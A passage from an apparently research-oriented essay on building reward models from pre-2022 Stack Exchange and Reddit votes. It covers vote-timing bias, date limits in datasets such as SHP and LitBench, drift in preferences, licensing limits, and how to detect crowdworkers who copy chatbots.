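| Askell and colleagues | A preferred, scores 6 and 5 | No pair, both score 6 |
| SHP-2 | No pair, because the earlier answer leads | B preferred |

Both answers are old enough to pass a cutoff based on post date, but late votes change the outcome under every rule. SHP-2's timing rule, which keeps a pair only if the later answer won, doesn't prevent this, because here the late votes create a pair that the rule would otherwise have excluded.

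B may well deserve its lead, perhaps because a new version of the language made its method the better one and readers who tried both voted accordingly. But the 16 votes may instead have come from accounts that run a chatbot, and the totals would look the same.

Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange replies had fewer than 10 upvotes and that many had none, so a few late votes can often decide the label. An answer that trails by one vote, for example, needs two more to win.

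A developer can apply a vote cutoff on Stack Exchange because its public data gives the day of each vote. Counting only votes cast by 30 November 2022 gives the totals on that date, except for votes since withdrawn or removed. The developer could also compute today's totals and count how many pairs change, to see how much the later votes matter.

But a vote cutoff increases the advantage of early answers, because an answer from October 2022 has had less than two months to collect votes, while one from 2012 has had ten years. That advantage is already large. Spangher and colleagues compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same Math Stack Exchange questions and found that the earlier answer had the higher score in 67.3 percent of all pairs and 76.4 percent of pairs at least five votes apart. The longer answer scored higher only 52.9 percent of the time, so timing predicted which answer scored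 higher much better than length did.

To reduce the problem, a developer could count each answer's votes over the same length of time after posting, such as the first year, and drop answers posted less than a year before the cutoff. The comparison would still be imperfect, since more people may have visited the site in one answer's first year than in the other's.

Reddit's public data doesn't show when each vote was cast. Like the Stanford team's SHP, Reddit archives hold only a comment's vote total at the time of capture. If an archive captured a comment a few minutes after it appeared, most of its votes are missing. If the capture dates from 2024, the total may include votes cast after ChatGPT's release. The best captures date from shortly before the cutoff and cover threads that were already months old.

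Without such captures, a developer could leave a margin by using only threads from before, say, mid-2022. Reddit threads get most of their readers early, so later votes should seldom change the order of the comments. Later votes could still change the order in threads that people keep finding through search engines, and marketers care most about these threads.

### What dataset builders did

Several well-known datasets do have date limits, but protection from machine-written text is hardly ever the stated reason.

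| Dataset | Dates of the text | Latest votes it could include | Reason given for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Posts from before 2023 | Probably early 2023 | None |
| SHP-2 | Posts from before 2023 | July 2023 | None |
| Wang and colleagues' 15 million pairs | Not stated | May 2025 | None |
| LitBench, training pairs | Before 2023, mostly 2014 to 2022 | Not stated | None |
| LitBench, test pairs | After 2 January 2023 | 2025 | Avoids overlap with training data |
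| CreativePreferences, new GitHub data | Mostly before 2023 | Not applicable | "Contamination control" |

SHP's cutoff is close to ChatGPT's release but a month too late. It also applies only to posts, so a comment on a December post could date from January. Anyone using SHP can fix both problems with the dates in the file. The licence note is dated March 2023, so few of SHP's votes are likely to come from after the release.

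*SHP-2* is more exposed to AI writing and voting because its builders uploaded the full Stack Exchange data on 14 July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT came out. They may have collected the vote totals earlier, but the upload record doesn't show when.

Wang and colleagues gathered as many posts, replies and votes from Stack Exchange as they could, and their description of the data gives no date range. Even if they included everything up to their paper's appearance in May 2025, newer questions would make up only about 5 percent of the Stack Overflow data. The late votes on older answers are harder to estimate.

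Fein and colleagues used the opposite cutoff. Their test set includes only r/WritingPrompts stories from 2023 onwards, which the AI judges were unlikely to have seen in training. This makes sense for a test, because a model might have memorized which old stories were popular. But chatbots could have written some of the newer stories, which the researchers describe as human-written. A developer who needs a test set has to accept one of these risks. I would use the newer stories here and run a good detector over them, since they average 550 words, about the length at which detectors work best.

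Spangher and colleagues come closest to excluding machine-written work on purpose. When they added new pull requests (proposed changes to code) from GitHub, they favoured those from before 2023 and called this "contamination control". They don't explain the term, but they presumably meant AI-written code, because a team worried about material already in models' training data would favour newer pull requests. However, only about 53 percent of that collection dates from before 2023, and they mention no such preference when describing their Stack Exchange, joke and story data.

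### What a frozen archive lacks

An archive that ends in 2022 has no votes on software, laws or events from later years. It also keeps votes for advice that is now outdated. An answer that recommends a software function its developers have since removed may still have hundreds of votes, and a reward model trained on the archive cannot detect that readers would now reject it.

The answers also differ from those a reward model has to score today. People wrote them, mostly in a few short paragraphs, whereas chatbots tend to write longer and more heavily formatted text. The Stanford team describes human-written SHP and machine-written HH-RLHF as very different but complementary, and trained its own preference models on both. Developers could likewise train a reward model first on an old archive, then on a smaller set of comparisons between current models' answers.

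The lack of growth may matter more to the largest developers. Wang and colleagues used each of their 15 million pairs only once. After about 12.6 million pairs, the loss of their largest model suddenly dropped, which they interpret as the model learning a more general way to represent preferences. If they are right, training on only 12 million pairs would have missed it, though they may be reading too much into one unusual moment in training. A cutoff at ChatGPT's release would probably have left them with over 14 million pairs, enough to reach the drop. But a developer who hopes that 30 million pairs would bring another one can't get them from an archive that no longer grows.

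Reusing the same pairs does not easily make up the shortfall either. The Stanford team advises against many passes over the data, because the same comment appears in several pairs and a model can quickly memorize it.

### Do preferences go out of date?

People's tastes change, so a reward model trained on old votes might get worse at predicting new ones. Spangher and colleagues tested this by retraining their full model only on data up to a certain year. They compared its predictions on later texts with those of the original model, which was trained on data from all years. The figures are AUROCs.

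| Judgement | Trained up to | Tested on | Model trained on all years | Model trained on early years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on r/Jokes | 2018 | 2019–20 | 0.783 | 0.741 |
| Press releases that news outlets picked up | 2021 | 2022–23 | 0.734 | 0.668 |
| Papers accepted by ICLR, an AI conference | 2024 | 2025 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Most-read BBC articles | 2022 | 2023–24 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Papers selected for special presentation | 2024 | 2025 | 0.595 | 0.587 |

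The models trained on older data did noticeably worse on jokes and press releases. On the other three kinds of text, the losses were small enough to be chance. Some of the difference arose because the early models also had less training data. For press releases, the early model trained on 1,550 texts instead of 1,969. The press release test was also small, with only 203 texts.

The result for jokes is the most relevant of the five because it is the only one that uses forum votes, and it is somewhat worrying. On the later jokes, the original model beat the rubric model by 0.060, but the retrained model beat a similarly retrained rubric model by only 0.007. The rubric model hardly aged. So the part of readers' taste that the rubric missed seems to be what went out of date, and capturing that part is the best reason to use votes instead of an AI judge. The comparison slightly favours the rubric,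 because the researchers found its criteria using jokes from all years and retrained only the weights.

There is less evidence for Stack Exchange because Spangher and colleagues didn't retrain the full model on its votes. A rubric model trained on Math Stack Exchange votes up to 2019 scored about 0.03 lower on later votes, a drop that could be due to chance. People's idea of a clear proof probably changes more slowly than their idea of a funny joke, but this experiment can't confirm that.

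Fein and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their reward model reached its 78 percent accuracy on stories newer than any in its training data, so old votes remain useful for judging newer stories. We don't know whether a model trained on newer votes would have done better.

Individuals change their minds as well. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study that asked people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Models trained on each participant's earlier answers made worse predictions over time. Some of this instability may be inattention, as the title suggests, and it is unclear how closely moral choices resemble votes on forum answers. A forum total also combines many people's votes, so it should be steadier than one person's opinion.

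Developers can allow for gradual change by giving older preferences less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a version of direct preference optimization that does this with a single discount factor:

weight of a preference = γ^age

With γ at 0.9 per year, a vote from 2022 would count 0.66 times as much as a new vote in 2026, and a vote from 2012 would count 0.23 times as much. The method allows preferences to change gradually or all at once, as long as the total change stays within a limit. But it requires the date of each preference, and public Reddit data gives only the date of the comment.

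Discounting older votes also works against a cutoff, because it gives the most weight to the newest votes, which are the most likely to include machine votes. Within a frozen archive, it can only make votes from 2022 count for more than votes from 2012, so the developer still can't learn what people came to like in 2025.

### Who may use the archive?

Old data has become harder for developers to get since 2022. Stack Exchange's users publish their posts under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. But in July 2024, the company began asking people who download its data to agree not to use it to train a large language model. That would seem to rule out training a reward model, which is usually a modified language model.

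Copies from before the change still exist, and an older copy is better for this purpose. One made at the end of November 2022 contains no later posts, edits or votes, so there is no need to filter each of these by date.

Reddit is more restrictive. The Stanford team scraped SHP under Reddit's terms for outside software, without an agreement with the company. Those terms say users own their posts and Reddit grants only a revocable licence to copy and display them. By July 2023 they also prohibited using posts for machine learning without the rightsholders' permission. Even before that, Reddit made it hard to collect more than the top 1,000 posts in a subreddit. The Stanford team got around this limit by searching for 25 similar posts for each top post.

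Reddit has since licensed its data to Google and OpenAI. It sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged scraping, and that October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three firms that it accused of collecting its data through Google's search results. Most university groups, unlike large developers, can't buy a licence.

Researchers now rely partly on independent archives. Ibrahim and Zaki took about 680,000 posts and 689,000 comments from Arctic Shift, a successor to Pushshift. They didn't collect usernames, and they kept no text after scoring it. Their use of the archive doesn't establish that a company could train a commercial model on the same material.

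Fein and colleagues were more cautious about publishing their test set. They released only the ID numbers of about 3,500 comments, with a program that fetches the text from Reddit. They had asked Reddit what its terms allowed but had received no reply when they submitted the paper. This arrangement lets people withdraw their stories by deleting them, but the test set will shrink as they do. Anyone who runs the program also gets the current text, including any edits that the original voters never saw.

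### Can paid judgements fill the gap?

The obvious way to cover newer topics is to pay people for new comparisons. A team as fast as Skywork's could produce only about 150,000 labels a year, but that would be enough to cover many of the subjects missing from a 2022 archive.

Paid workers can also hand the job to a chatbot. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent used a language model. In a later study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, they and their colleagues estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut that share by about half. But workers who had been asked not to use AI left more of the important information out of their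 summaries.

These 2023 figures are for writing tasks on an open marketplace. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to cheat. But cheating is harder to catch, because a choice of A or B leaves no text for a detector to examine.

Survey companies often catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as a question that tells the reader to pick the third option. These checks no longer work against AI. For a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes surveys while pretending to be a particular person. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. A developer who buys judgements from an anonymous online panel therefore has much the same problem as a forum.

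Developers have some advantages over forums. They can hire a small group of people they know, pay them by the hour so they gain nothing by rushing, and have them work on supervised computers. They can also permit AI, as Skywork did, and record how people use it, although this works better for checking facts than for learning people's tastes.

Another option is to mix in pairs on which people and AI judges are known to disagree. Suppose trusted annotators prefer answer A in 80 percent of such pairs, while the popular chatbots choose A in 10 percent. If the choices are independent, ten of these pairs would do quite well at separating people who judge for themselves from people who copy a chatbot. Someone judging for themselves would have about a 0.6 percent chance of choosing A fewer than five times, and someone copying a chatbot would have about a 0.2 percent chance of choosing it at least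 five times.

The test would be unfair to people who honestly share a chatbot's taste, so a low score should lead to a conversation rather than automatic dismissal. The developer would also have to keep the pairs secret and replace them as models change. If AI judges come to agree with people on nearly everything, such pairs will be hard to find, but there will be less reason to worry about whether a person or an AI made each choice.
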